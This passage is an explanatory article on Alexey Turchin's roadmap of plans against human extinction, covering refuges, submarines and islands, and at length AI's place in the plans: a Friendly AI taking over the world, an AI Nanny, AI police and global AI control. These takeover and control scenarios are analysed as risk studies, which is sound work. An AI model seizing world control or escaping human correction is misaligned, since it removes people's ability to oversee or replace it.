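# Alexey Turchin's Plans A–D roadmap for preventing human extinction

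## What the roadmap is and how it is organized

Alexey Turchin's roadmap is a one-page chart that sorts about a hundred proposals for preventing human extinction into a grid. The rows hold the plans in fallback order: Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, Plan B is to survive it, Plan C is to leave information about humanity for a later civilization to find, and Plan D is a collection of ideas with a very low chance of working. The last row lists bad plans, which Turchin rejects because they would raise the risk. The columns show each plan's stages over time, from early research to a civilization that almost nothing could destroy.

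Turchin is a Russian researcher on existential risk and life extension. By 2008 he was working on a Russian-language book, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*. By 2018 he was vice president of the Foundation Science for Life Extension and had founded a startup, Digital Immortality Now.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, points out that this includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers and some dystopias in which everyone stays alive. Turchin's target is narrower. In *Roadmap*, the post that introduced the map on the discussion forum LessWrong, Turchin (2015) told a reader that he preferred the phrase "human extinction risks" because it was clearer. He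 wanted at least a few *Homo sapiens* to be alive at any given time. He granted that this was not the best possible definition and that it should extend to posthumans who descend from humans and share much with them. But he thought a real catastrophe this century would be a visible, physical process of destruction, far removed from arguments over humanity's full potential.

Turchin wanted to put the existing proposals in order. By 2015 many people had proposed remedies, usually one each. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI, a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity, which could then stop every other danger. The writer David Brin argued for a "transparent society" in which everyone can watch everyone else. Bostrom wanted beneficial technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, and the legal scholar Richard Posner favoured legal and economic tools. In *Approaches to the Prevention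 of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin (2018) called the lack of structure among such ideas a "meta-problem" because it makes it hard to choose the right plan or carry out several in the right order. He knew of only one comprehensive plan that anyone was pursuing, Elon Musk's combination of AI projects, clean energy and a colony on Mars.

A complete list was also meant to guard against availability bias, the habit of giving most weight to whatever comes to mind first. Turchin likes such lists. In *A map: Typology of human extinction risks*, Turchin (2015) describes how a geologist, a family friend, told him about a design for a nuclear-powered probe that would melt its way through the Earth's mantle. Turchin saw it as a possible doomsday weapon, and reasoned that if one acquaintance outside the field knew of such a thing, specialists elsewhere must know of many more. He collected around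 100 risks and arranged them like a periodic table, hoping this would help predict risks nobody had named. The prevention map is the counterpart to that table, and its empty cells likewise prompt people to look for something to fill them.

Turchin limits the 2018 paper to what he calls top-down measures, which would work against many dangers at once and perhaps against unknown ones. Bottom-up measures, such as flu vaccine stockpiles and asteroid deflection, each target one danger. They can work very well, but nobody can be sure that a collection of them covers every danger.

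### Versions

The first public version appeared on LessWrong as a PDF on 1 June 2015, with a small cash prize for every new idea that Turchin accepted. At one reader's suggestion, he partly replaced the original timeline with "steps". Readers' suggestions that summer also led to a branch of Plan A on the decentralized monitoring of risks.

Turchin then explained the revised map in an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. A companion text from 2015, about 50 pages long, covers the whole map and is the fullest statement of the assumptions behind the roadmap, including its dates and its picture of the future.

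In *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (2017), Turchin redrew the chart and regrouped Plans A and B. Its copyright line runs from 2014 to 2017, so he had started work before the LessWrong post. In his 2018 paper in the journal *Human Prospect*, he set out the reasoning at length and cut the map down to a small table. He reports there that he evaluated around 100 ideas for the map, 21 of them from the crowdsourcing. He announced the paper and a new version of the map on the blog Lifeboat News on 24 December 2018.

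### The vertical axis: plans that take over from one another

The lettered plans come from ordinary contingency planning, and Turchin cites nuclear safety engineering as an example. Having a Plan B to start if Plan A fails raises the total chance of success. Plan A could be the most effective plan or the one that acts closest to the cause of the problem. In the 2018 paper, Turchin chooses the second option because a planner who begins there can still try Plan B afterwards.

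His example is nuclear war. Plan A is to prevent it. If it comes anyway, Plan B is to protect the country with a missile shield, and Plan C is to survive the war in civil refuges. Each plan meets the disaster one link further down the chain of cause and effect. (The letters only mark positions in a chain. In the nuclear example Plan C means surviving, while on the roadmap survival is Plan B.)

For extinction risks in general, Plan A deals with the root of the problem and Plan B with its consequences. Plan C matters only if Plan B has also failed and nobody is left. Turchin also allows for measures between A and B, such as limiting the size of a catastrophe or slowing its spread.

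Each plan comes into force only when the one above it has failed, but the 2018 paper recommends preparing them all at the same time, so that people can go straight to Plan B once Plan A appears to be failing. A colony on Mars takes decades to build, so someone has to be building it while others work on Friendly AI. Turchin thinks separate groups could work on the plans independently at first but would have to collaborate later. In the 2015 text, however, he writes that it may make sense to concentrate on a single plan if resources run short, and he asks who would get to choose it.

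Turchin's second example, global warming, shows a weakness in the rule. Plan A is to cut carbon emissions, Plan B is to remove carbon from the atmosphere, and Plan C is an emergency measure such as dimming sunlight with aerosols. Plan B might be much easier than Plan A, which needs many countries to act together. But going ahead with Plan B would mean abandoning Plan A, and Turchin says this message discourages efforts to restrict carbon, which is why discussions of geoengineering are unpopular. If even discussing a fallback can weaken the first plan, then preparing all the plans at once has a drawback that the roadmap has no way of showing.

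Some failures also leave no backup plan. Turchin notes that humanity could build a world-governing superintelligent AI only once. If that AI were not benevolent, it would prevent any other from appearing and might itself cause extinction.

The vertical axis combines the order of causes with a ranking by chance of success. An arrow along the side of the 2017 map indicates that chances of success are greater towards the top, and a note describes Plans B, C and D as progressively worse. In the 2018 paper, Turchin argues that preventing an extinction-level catastrophe is simpler and more likely to work than surviving one. That is plausible as a general rule, but the ranking is best read as a default, because Turchin later accepts that Plan B may have the better chance in certain situations. His example is nuclear submarines, a refuge that adds no new danger.

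Turchin puts an idea in Plan D if it is very unlikely to work or rests on speculative assumptions, and among the bad plans if he expects it to do harm. Neither category is part of the causal chain. Asking aliens for help, for example, would count as prevention or rescue if there were any reason to think it would succeed.

A year later, Turchin applied the same scheme to personal immortality. In *Multilevel Strategy for Personal Immortality* (Turchin, 2019), Plan A is fighting aging, Plan B is cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival), Plan C is digital immortality and Plan D is "Big World immortality". Here too, a person has to prepare all four plans in advance.

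### The horizontal axis: five steps

Every plan passes through roughly the same stages, whatever its letter, and these are the columns of the grid.

- **Step 1** is understanding: finding out what the risks are and developing a theory of how to prevent them.
- **Step 2** is preparation. People promote the plan, raise money and build the infrastructure. Turchin holds that nobody can complete this step successfully without Step 1.
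- **Step 3** puts protective measures in place with the technology that already exists, such as bans on dangerous technologies or video surveillance. The 2017 map dates it to 2025–2050.
- **Step 4** brings in measures that depend on future technology, and the 2017 map dates it to 2050–2100. Turchin's examples are an AI Nanny, which is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for a limited AI that watches over the world and holds back dangerous technology, and a "nanoshield" against self-replicating microscopic robots.
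- **Step 5** is the end state, which Turchin calls "indestructibility". The probability of a global catastrophe is then almost zero and civilization can last indefinitely.

In the 2018 paper's grid, for example, the row for international cooperation starts with modelling the risks and moves on to winning social support. The third stage is a "super UN" with power over global dangers, and the fourth is high-tech shields. The grid has no column for Step 5.

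Most of the reasoning about this axis concerns the choice between Steps 3 and 4. Low-tech measures can do only so much, but they cost less and can start sooner, so they are more likely to happen and have more years to protect people. They also take less money from other projects. However, new technology may make them obsolete by creating dangers they weren't designed for or better defences against the old ones. High-tech measures could permanently end most of the risks, but Turchin warns that they may pose risks of their own. Simple and ambitious versions of the same project can differ greatly in scale. When Turchin and Brian Green studied submarines as refuges, they identified eight stages, with costs from $1 million to $100 billion and preparation times from 5 to 30 years.

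The steps suit some rows better than others. Turchin says in the 2015 text that they fit international control best, though every plan needs them. When a LessWrong reader asked whether the boxes in one branch of Plan A should have connecting links, Turchin answered that they were themes or ideas and did not follow from one another. The 2018 table has the same problem in its row of bad ideas, which spreads depopulation, controlled regression, hoping for the best and stopping research on existential risk across the four columns, though nobody would carry them out in sequence. Plan D has a single entry, messages to aliens. The horizontal axis is a real timeline for international cooperation or refuges, but in these last rows it mostly provides space to list ideas.

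### The future behind the dates

The dates depend on Turchin's forecast in the 2015 text. He assumes that technology is the main driving force of history, that it grows exponentially, and that strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level, will exist by around 2050. The 2017 map also puts the boundary between low-tech and high-tech defence at around 2050. Turchin's model resembles the one popularized by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom he criticizes for being too optimistic and leaving out global risks.

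Turchin knew of alternatives to his timeline. Some forecasters expected faster-than-exponential growth, leading to a singularity around 2030, when change would become too fast to foresee. Economists and political forecasters usually assume slow linear change, which Turchin considers quite good for forecasts of five to ten years. The Club of Rome, a think tank known for its warnings about the limits to growth, had modelled a sharp fall in production and population around mid-century. The essayist Nassim Taleb holds that unpredictable events decide the future, which would make any timeline of little use. Turchin called his own choice relatively cautious and said that the dates on the map could move by decades.

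How far they move matters a good deal for the plans. Step 3 measures are valuable mainly because they protect people for many years before anything better exists, and they lose most of those years if strong AI comes well before 2050. Steps 1 and 2 would also have less time, since the theory has to be ready before the technology is. The 2018 paper is less affected because Turchin says in it only that nanotechnology, biotechnology and strong AI will mature at some point in the 21st century.

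### What changed between versions

The lettered plans kept their basic meaning throughout. What moved was the material inside Plans A and B.

| Version | Plan A: prevent | Plan B: survive | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 text | A1 global monitoring (international or decentralized); A2 Friendly AI; A3 resilience; A4 space colonization | Shelters and bunkers | Five steps; strong AI around 2050 |
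| 2017 map | A1 peaceful integration; A2 world takeover; A3 non-global solutions | B1 resilience; B2 space colonization; B3 bunkers | Step 3 in 2025–2050; Step 4 in 2050–2100 |
| 2018 paper | A1 peaceful integration; A2 world takeover; A3 lowering risks | B1 resilience; B2 space colonization; B3 refuges | Five steps in the text, four in the table; no dates |

Moving resilience and space colonization down to Plan B made the map consistent with its own causal test, which separates prevention from survival. A colony on Mars does nothing to stop a pandemic or a war on Earth, but it gives some people a chance to survive one. The 2015 text had already given both the same low odds as the bunkers, so their promise was little reason to keep them in Plan A either.

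In 2015, Turchin divided Plan A by instrument, with monitoring in one branch and AI in another. From 2017, he divided it mainly by whether the control needed to make the world safe would be established peacefully or by takeover. As a result, Friendly AI, which previously had its own branch, is now grouped with unification through world war under the heading "world takeover".

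## Plan A: preventing the catastrophe, and the place of AI

Plan A assumes that people could destroy themselves if a dangerous technology reaches a dangerous actor, so prevention means keeping the two apart. Turchin's examples in the 2018 paper are a terrorist with a virus, a "mad scientist" with a reckless experiment, a dictator who starts work on a doomsday machine, and an AI programmer who overestimates his ability to control AI. Natural disasters such as a supervolcano have "zero actor", and the failure in those cases is people's inability to predict and prevent them.

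Prevention gets harder as technology becomes cheaper and more dangerous and more people can get hold of it. Turchin therefore treats prevention as a problem of control, meaning the ability to monitor many possible sources of risk, foresee what they could lead to, and act. Control has to cover the whole Earth, since any gap would become a haven for dangerous work, and some of the actors that need watching are states. It also has to distinguish safe research from dangerous research. Turchin asks how anyone would tell a scientist working on a safe viral vector, a harmless virus that carries genes into cells, from one working on a dangerous flu.

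### Four routes to global control

Turchin sees four ways to reach that level of control. Two are peaceful, and two are "revolutionary", which he considers riskier from the outset.

The most familiar version of Plan A is international control by a "super UN". It would grow out of joint research and international law and end in "active shields", a kind of immune system that uses advanced technology to control other technology. Governments already do some of this work. The United States searches for near-Earth asteroids, and many countries worked together against Ebola. Turchin thinks the approach suits well-known, fairly predictable dangers. But he doubts that anyone can unite the planet without wars, and he expects that nobody could control the world government that might result. He also thinks large institutions tend to predict badly and therefore overuse force, whereas more foresight would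 let them act earlier and more gently.

Decentralized monitoring relies on citizens and networks to watch for risks. Turchin includes David Brin's transparent society here, along with OpenAI's original idea of spreading AI as widely as was safe. The 2017 map adds whistle-blowers, local health authorities and prizes for anyone who identifies a risk. Turchin also wants education and advertising to make people more averse to risk. He thinks such networks would handle new dangers better than governments, which adapt too slowly. However, they have little power to enforce rules on a laboratory or country that insists on secrecy.

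The third route is a Friendly AI that takes over the world. Turchin reasons that if control depends mainly on predicting the future, then preventing extinction is an informational problem, and a powerful AI is the best tool for solving it. But the AI would have to be a military one at some stage to take over. It would also have to work on the first try, which he calls very unlikely.

Turchin lists a totalitarian world government last and says he does not advocate it. It could emerge from a world war or from a takeover by someone with a superweapon. The war might bring new weapons into use, and the resulting government would have no check on its corruption or mistakes. It would probably use AI for constant video surveillance and even thought control. Many people regard permanent totalitarianism as an existential catastrophe itself, so Turchin accepts that this route may be a bad plan. He labels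 world takeover "bad plan?" on the 2017 map.

All four routes lead to almost the same result, a worldwide surveillance system in which some form of AI predicts catastrophes early enough to stop them. The system could be run by a single superintelligence, a distributed network of AIs, or a narrow AI (one built for a limited task) at the centre of a large array of sensors. The routes differ mainly in who ends up with power over the Earth. Their supporters can work together for years before that question arises, but Turchin counts it as a major global risk because rival claimants could start a world war over it. He has no solution beyond the hope that peaceful integration will win.

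A few measures avoid the struggle for power. One is differential technological development, Bostrom's idea of introducing beneficial technologies first. Another is to increase society's wisdom faster than its technology advances, where wisdom means the ability to foresee the consequences of new technologies. Turchin mentions that this could be an alternative to invasive control, but he treats it as auxiliary and doesn't say how to achieve it.

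### Where AI appears on the map

AI has several roles in Plan A, some of which conflict. Turchin calls AI the biggest existential risk and says that international cooperation is ineffective against it. He would use a super UN against asteroids and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He prefers a beneficial superintelligence against dangerous AI, nanotechnology and advanced biotechnology, because existing governments are less prepared for these threats.

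Whoever does the monitoring can also use AI. In 2018 Turchin pointed to facial recognition in China, and he expected governments to use AI to scan the internet for dangerous activity and to build "world models" from social network data. The 2017 map pairs an "x-risk police" with a narrow AI expert system. It also lists a "worldwide AI-control system" among its high-tech shields, which could mean a system that polices AI or one that AI runs.

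The AI Nanny, a system between a tool and a ruler, would not improve itself, but the superintelligent guardian could. Turchin lays out the guardian's full development path on the 2017 map. Supporters study Friendly AI theory, raise money and slow down other AI projects. Researchers then develop a solid theory of human values and decision-making and share it with every AI developer. Finally, the AI goes through a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump to superhuman ability, becomes the dominant force on Earth, and ends suffering, involuntary death and existential risks.

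Another entry, "Create AI soon", has its own "bad plan?" label. The reasoning is probably the same as in the map's box on high-speed technological development: humanity should pass through the window of risk as quickly as possible. That could make sense if most of the danger came from other technologies and AI could deal with them. But if AI is the biggest danger, as Turchin says, hurrying brings that danger closer and leaves less time to make AI safe. The label is absent from the 2018 table, which keeps only a "technological speed-up".

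The roadmap's bad plans include the idea that if humanity had to choose how to die out, an unfriendly AI might be better than a pandemic, because it could preserve a memory of humanity and some human values.

### One attempt

Turchin recognizes that his case for a guardian AI is circular. An AI that predicts and controls events well enough to prevent every catastrophe could also cause one. He writes, "The best instrument of risk prevention is itself the main risk", and he sees the same problem in world government.

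A world-governing AI allows no second attempt, because the power it needs to stop rivals and protect the world would also stop anyone from replacing it. Diplomats, by comparison, can usually negotiate a new treaty when one collapses. Plan B would be of little use either, since refuges offer hardly any protection against a hostile AI.

Turchin still thinks that a global superintelligence would be the most stable long-term solution, because it could predict catastrophes far in advance. His preferred version of Plan A is meant to provide much of that benefit without the risk of building a superintelligence. It starts with raising awareness of global risks, which he hopes will lead to effective international cooperation alongside decentralized monitoring. A strong super UN based on world democracy may follow, with a mandate to deal with global problems. The super UN would get an AI Nanny only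 in the later stages. This is a narrow AI for surveillance and prediction that is neither superintelligent nor able to improve itself.

This order has the clear advantage that people set up a legitimate authority before they give it a powerful instrument. But Turchin relies on international cooperation for the whole early part of the plan, after saying that cooperation doesn't work against the biggest risk. The sequence can succeed only if the super UN is in place before anyone builds a dangerous AI.

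### Local and global solutions

Turchin examined the AI part in more detail in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), written with David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after global disasters, and the ethicist Brian Green. They point out that most proposals for AI safety are local, meaning that they explain how to give one AI good goals or how to confine it. A global solution has to ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. Even if one laboratory aligned its own AI perfectly, a careless team in another country could still build a dangerous one. Turchin and his coauthors sort global solutions into four groups by how many AIs there would eventually be: no AI, one AI, many AIs, and AI with humans inside it.

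Preventing AI altogether would require an enforceable global ban. Turchin and colleagues consider a UN agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes, but conclude that it would have to be able to use force, possibly even nuclear weapons, and would amount to a world government. They expect little support for such an agency without a spectacular accident, such as a computer virus that learns as it spreads and crashes hundreds of hijacked airliners into nuclear power plants. Another option is to restrict a scarce ingredient, such as computer chips. They counted only about 200 chip factories in the world, but closing them might not prevent AI because existing computers might suffice. They reject all these options as unethical, because people would lose the benefits of AI, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build it is so strong.

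With one AI, the first superintelligence prevents all others, as in the Friendly AI takeover. The 2019 paper adds an objection that holds even if the AI's goals are perfect. If an American team built the AI, it would have to stop a Chinese team from building another, which could count as an act of war. A rival who saw this coming might launch a nuclear strike first, so a Friendly AI could cause a catastrophe before it was switched on. Even the intention to create such an AI could attract the attention of secret services, and publicly suggesting that the first AI should take over the world could have legal consequences.

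The AI Nanny belongs to the same group. Goertzel's version would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, links to worldwide surveillance, command of a large force of robots and an explicit set of goals. It would keep the planet under control while people work out how to build something better. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making such a Nanny safe would mean solving almost every problem that a self-improving AI poses. Turchin and colleagues add that someone still has to give the Nanny its power, either by conquest or by a peaceful union of states that is unlikely under present conditions.

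They respond by dividing the idea into four levels:

- a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI;
- a large AI from an international project, which relies on stored knowledge more than on flexible reasoning;
- an "AI police" made up of many narrow AIs;
- a highly intelligent Nanny of the kind Goertzel proposed.

The paper describes the last of these as far above humans as humans are above apes, which is well beyond "somewhat above" human level. Turchin's preferred Nanny is lower on the scale, so much of Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection doesn't apply to it, but a weaker system may also be worse at catching a capable opponent. The authors hope for a level at which the Nanny can control research and people can still control the Nanny, but they don't show that such a level exists.

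If there are many AIs, they could restrain one another. Together they would be more intelligent than any rogue AI and could overpower it, as the immune system can overpower a single cancerous cell. Because they would have different goals, a mistake in one would also matter less. Openness between research teams could help create this balance by preventing any team from gaining a decisive lead. However, Bostrom found that the risk rises with the number of competing teams, and he worried that openness would accelerate dangerous research. A rogue AI might also do its damage before the others could react, for example by releasing a virus. The balance could end in war or in the victory of one AI.

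Humans might instead become part of the AI, through brain implants or "uploads", which are digital copies of human minds. There would then be no separate machine to align, but the outcome would depend heavily on the ethics of the person at the AI's core. Bostrom objects that a more powerful AI could later arise inside such a system and no longer need the humans. Uploading technology is also a long way off.

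After reviewing all four groups, the authors favour local designs that could spread safely. One is Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialized tools do the work of a superintelligence without pursuing aims of their own. Others are human-AI organizations that improve themselves, cheap AIs with built-in limits, and AI safety sold as a service, like antivirus software. Several of these could also supply the AI police. The authors say the world lacks the coordination to create an AI Nanny, although they submitted the paper eight days before Turchin announced the 2018 article that recommends one. The two papers answer different questions. In the 2018 article, Turchin describes what humanity as a whole could do, and he admits that this plan "has no agent". The 2019 list is closer to what companies and researchers could start on their own.

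### The dates

Turchin's preferred sequence needs time, and the 2017 map allows 25 years of low-tech defence before 2050. Forecast dates for advanced AI have since moved much closer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters, from the AI Futures Project, also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is closer to what Turchin means by strong AI.

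Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even in the forecasters' most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect from AI by November was under 4%. Their forecast has changed quickly and could change again, but their simpler extrapolations, which use several measures, also point to a superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, more than twenty years earlier than on the map.

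If Lifland and colleagues are right, low-tech defences have two or three years to work instead of 25, and there is still no super UN. The early dates undermine the order of Turchin's plan more than its individual measures. He says international control suits short time horizons or a stagnating, low-tech future, while AI is better at controlling an "exponentially exploding" one. The forecast describes an explosion on a short horizon, so his rule supports both approaches. The Friendly AI route is also in doubt, because Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher. They add that China could probably steal the recipe for training one, which would give a dangerous technology to a new actor.

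### Another Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario also named "Plan A". Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose the name because the scenario is a recommendation and not a prediction. The phrase is common in ordinary planning, so the shared name is no evidence of Turchin's influence. *AI 2040* also has Plans B, C, D and S, but these are other ways the United States might respond to superintelligence, and none corresponds to Turchin's bunkers or time capsules. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, uses the letters to rank how much political will exists and how much time that will allows for safety work, from strong international cooperation and about ten years under Plan A down to a small team inside a company under Plan D.

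Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, does treat the letters as fallbacks. He groups the AI Futures Project's plans into Plan A (a global pause) and Plan C (safety-minded companies use whatever lead they have over their rivals to do alignment research). Like Turchin, he wants people to prepare for both at once. On Turchin's map, both would belong to Plan A because they would count as prevention.

The resemblance is stronger in the order of events. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes that order in detail. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as able as the greatest human geniuses, keep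 them in heavily guarded data centres and have them work on alignment. Around 2040, once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make policy.

Like Turchin's roadmap, the scenario *AI 2040* puts cooperation and monitoring first and gives AI authority only at a late stage. An AI that leaves policy to people but can refuse to launch nuclear missiles is also quite similar to an AI Nanny. But Turchin wants a world democracy, whereas *AI 2040* depends on a deal between two rival powers, with other countries as observers with little say. The scenario also goes on to superintelligence, which Turchin's preferred sequence leaves out.

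*AI 2040* also gives a more specific answer to the problem of control. Turchin and colleagues doubted that limits on chip production would work because so many computers already existed. The scenario's planners propose to find those computers, and they estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. The remaining 1.5% would be a haven of the kind Turchin warned about. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners calculate that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage. This gives the two governments a deadline for finishing the work on alignment, whereas Turchin's sequence has none.

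In the group's scenario, the two governments reach their deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Four months after publishing the scenario, the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before that deal. Lifland and colleagues now call it incredibly urgent to pause or slow the most advanced AI development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The 2017 map also includes freezing dangerous projects, but only after the research and preparation stages.

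## Plans B, C and D: survival, traces and last resorts

Turchin divides Plan B, survival, into resilience, escape and hiding.

Resilience means limiting the scale of a catastrophe or making people and buildings harder to destroy. The simple measures are food stockpiles, better medicine, a larger population and more variety in where and how people live. In the later, much stranger steps on the 2017 map, people might replace their biological parts, split into several successor species, or move into simulated worlds inside small self-powered computers.

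The only possible escape is into space, first to space stations as temporary asylums, then to colonies on the Moon and Mars, and finally to the asteroids and the stars. In his 2015 article *Plan of action to prevent human extinction risks*, Turchin points out that distance would not protect people from guided missiles, a hostile AI or a biological weapon that works as slowly as AIDS. Large spacecraft could also serve as weapons. He has observed elsewhere that the possible size of man-made catastrophes has grown faster than civilization has spread, so settling a few more worlds may not be enough.

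Hiding means refuges on Earth, and Turchin has worked this option out in the most detail.

### The narrow band where refuges help

In 2016 Turchin drew a separate map of refuges, sorted by the technology they require and their distance from an ordinary city home. He concluded that refuges help in only a narrow range of catastrophes. For example, existing shelters would be enough if an asteroid less than 1 km across hit the Earth, but no known shelter would save anyone if it were more than 20 km across.

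Other dangers follow the same pattern. Turchin expects enough people to survive a natural pandemic, an ordinary nuclear war or even a supervolcano without special refuges. Runaway global warming or self-replicating nanorobots would kill even people in refuges. The dangers he places between these extremes are several simultaneous pandemics, a nuclear war far larger than the Cold War could have produced, worldwide radioactive contamination, and an army of robots with limited intelligence. Turchin writes that no shelter could work against unfriendly AI.

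Every shelter design has drawbacks. A large shelter can hold enough people to restart civilization, but it is expensive, enemies will know where it is, and desperate outsiders may bring in an infection. Small shelters are easier to hide and people can build many of them, but each gives weaker protection for a shorter time. A shelter that could withstand advanced nanotechnology would require advanced nanotechnology to build, so it would be ready only after the danger had arrived. Shelters could also make a catastrophe more likely if they encouraged risky behaviour or gave an attacker somewhere to survive.

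The philosopher Nick Beckstead had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). He describes a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then help civilization recover in a way nobody outside could. The third condition is hard to meet because the world already has many accidental refuges. Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its entire population. Submarine crews spend months underwater, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live in isolation.

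Beckstead found only two scenarios in which the people in a refuge might be the sole survivors: a pandemic designed to kill everybody, and a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon with unusually long-lasting fallout. He doubted both, because an attacker would have to make a special effort to infect isolated peoples, and there is no public record of anyone building a cobalt bomb. After a famine or a social collapse, a refuge would add very little to the world's remaining food and skills. Its most plausible advantage would be having a well-coordinated group with supplies and expertise in one place while other survivors were scattered. Beckstead suspected that biosecurity, nuclear security or research on emergency food would do more good than refuges.

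Turchin agreed in 2016 that refuges are only marginally useful and should not be the main focus, but he still wanted humanity to spend part of its budget on them. He disputes how wide a range of catastrophes refuges would help with. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Green argue that new technology could make engineered pandemics and radioactive contamination much more likely within 20 years. They add that refuges may protect against dangers nobody has thought of. Beckstead had already considered this last argument. Since refuges are a poor match for nearly all the known catastrophes, he saw no reason to expect a better match with the unknown ones.

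### Submarines

Turchin's preferred refuge is a converted nuclear submarine, painted yellow to show it is peaceful. Nuclear submarines already make their own power, oxygen and fresh water, and they are hard to find. The sea also cools their reactors. Deep bunkers are harder to cool because rock gets about 25°C hotter with every kilometre of depth.

Turchin and Green use the American Ohio-class submarine as their example. Each one has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles that weigh 59 tons each. If the navy replaced the missiles with 1,416 tons of supplies, and each person used 5 kg a day, the supplies would last 1,827 days, or five years. They think a submarine could operate for about that long at most without an overhaul in port. The longest known stay underwater is only about three months, but they expect that in most scenarios the crew could surface much sooner than five years.

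One crew might be enough to restart the population. Genetic evidence suggests that groups of around 70 people founded the populations of Polynesia and the New World. A common rule in ecology is that a species needs at least 50 breeding individuals to avoid severe inbreeding and 500 to adapt over the long term, so a single crew would leave little margin for accidents. Turchin and Green estimate that even in the best case, the survivors would need nearly 300 years to grow to a million people.

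They set out eight stages, from what navies already have to a design that depends on future technology:

| Stage | Time independent of the surface | Cost | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing military submarines | 3–4 months | Nothing extra | Now (2017) |
| Survival as an additional military mission | 4 months | $1–100 million | About 2020 |
| One old submarine converted into a refuge | 6 months | About $1 billion | 2025 |
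| One new purpose-built refuge | 2 years or more | $2 billion | 2030 |
| A very large "ark" for several generations | 10–100 years | $20 billion | 2040 |
| A fleet of about ten refuges | 2 years or more | $100 billion | 2040 |
| The same fleet with a port island for each | 50 years | $200 billion | 2040–2050 |
| High-tech submarines carrying embryos | Hundreds of years | Not estimated | After 2050 |

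These ranges are wider than those summarized in the 2018 roadmap paper, and all the figures are rough. In the text of the submarine paper, for example, the ark costs up to $100 billion.

Turchin and Green recommend the early stages but probably not the later ones, which would take money from biosafety and safe AI and might be obsolete before they were finished. In the second stage, navies would put more women in submarine crews, load seeds, books and tools, and train people to rebuild. Because this is a modest change to existing practice, it might be worth making even for a small chance of success. Turchin and Green put the chance that submarines would ensure human survival at between 1 and 10%, depending on the event.

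They also use asteroids to argue that the range of catastrophes in which submarines would help is wider than it looks. Asteroids 10 km across are about 30 times rarer than those 1 km across, and 100 km asteroids are about 30 times rarer again. If humanity would survive a 10 km impact only with submarines, then about 97% of impacts are too small to require them, 3% are the size at which they would help, and 0.1% are too large. Submarines would therefore save humanity in about 30 out of 31 impacts that would otherwise cause extinction.

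This is a reasonable reply for dangers that become rarer as they become larger. But Turchin and Green put the chance of a large impact in the next century below 0.01%, so the argument is most convincing for a danger that people are very unlikely to face. They also accept that the calculation doesn't work for some other catastrophes, such as a malicious superintelligence, which would always be too powerful.

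### Islands

A submarine crew would eventually have to land somewhere. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018), Turchin and Green look for a remote island with fertile land, energy, a harbour, a population of 100 to 1,000, and hills high enough to escape a tsunami. They prefer one with no airport, because aircraft spread disease. As precedent, they report that strict quarantine kept New Caledonia and American Samoa free of deaths from the 1918 flu.

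Kerguelen, a French territory in the southern Indian Ocean, is one of the most attractive of the 15 islands they compare. It is about 3,000 km from Réunion and has no airport. About 45 people live there at a research station, and the island has some 3,000 sheep. Its main weakness is that it has no large trees, so survivors couldn't build boats and might never leave.

Islands suit long but fairly mild catastrophes, whereas submarines and bunkers suit short, intense ones. Turchin and Green therefore recommend combining all three, with a bunker on a remote island that also serves as a submarine base. Larger islands, such as New Zealand's, might keep most of their technology after a collapse elsewhere and repopulate the Earth within several centuries. This resembles the benefit Beckstead found most plausible, that a coordinated group would preserve useful skills.

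The islands paper is slightly more hopeful about AI than the refuge map. A hostile AI might decide that hunting down small groups in remote places was not worth the resources if they posed no immediate risk to it, although that calculation could change. *Plan B in AI Safety approach*, a post on LessWrong, also raises the possibility that an unfriendly AI would not kill everyone, depending on factors such as its goals and the risk that the remaining humans would build a rival AI. In either case, the refuge could not stop the AI, so people would survive only if it had no reason to kill them.

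### Plan C: a message on the Moon

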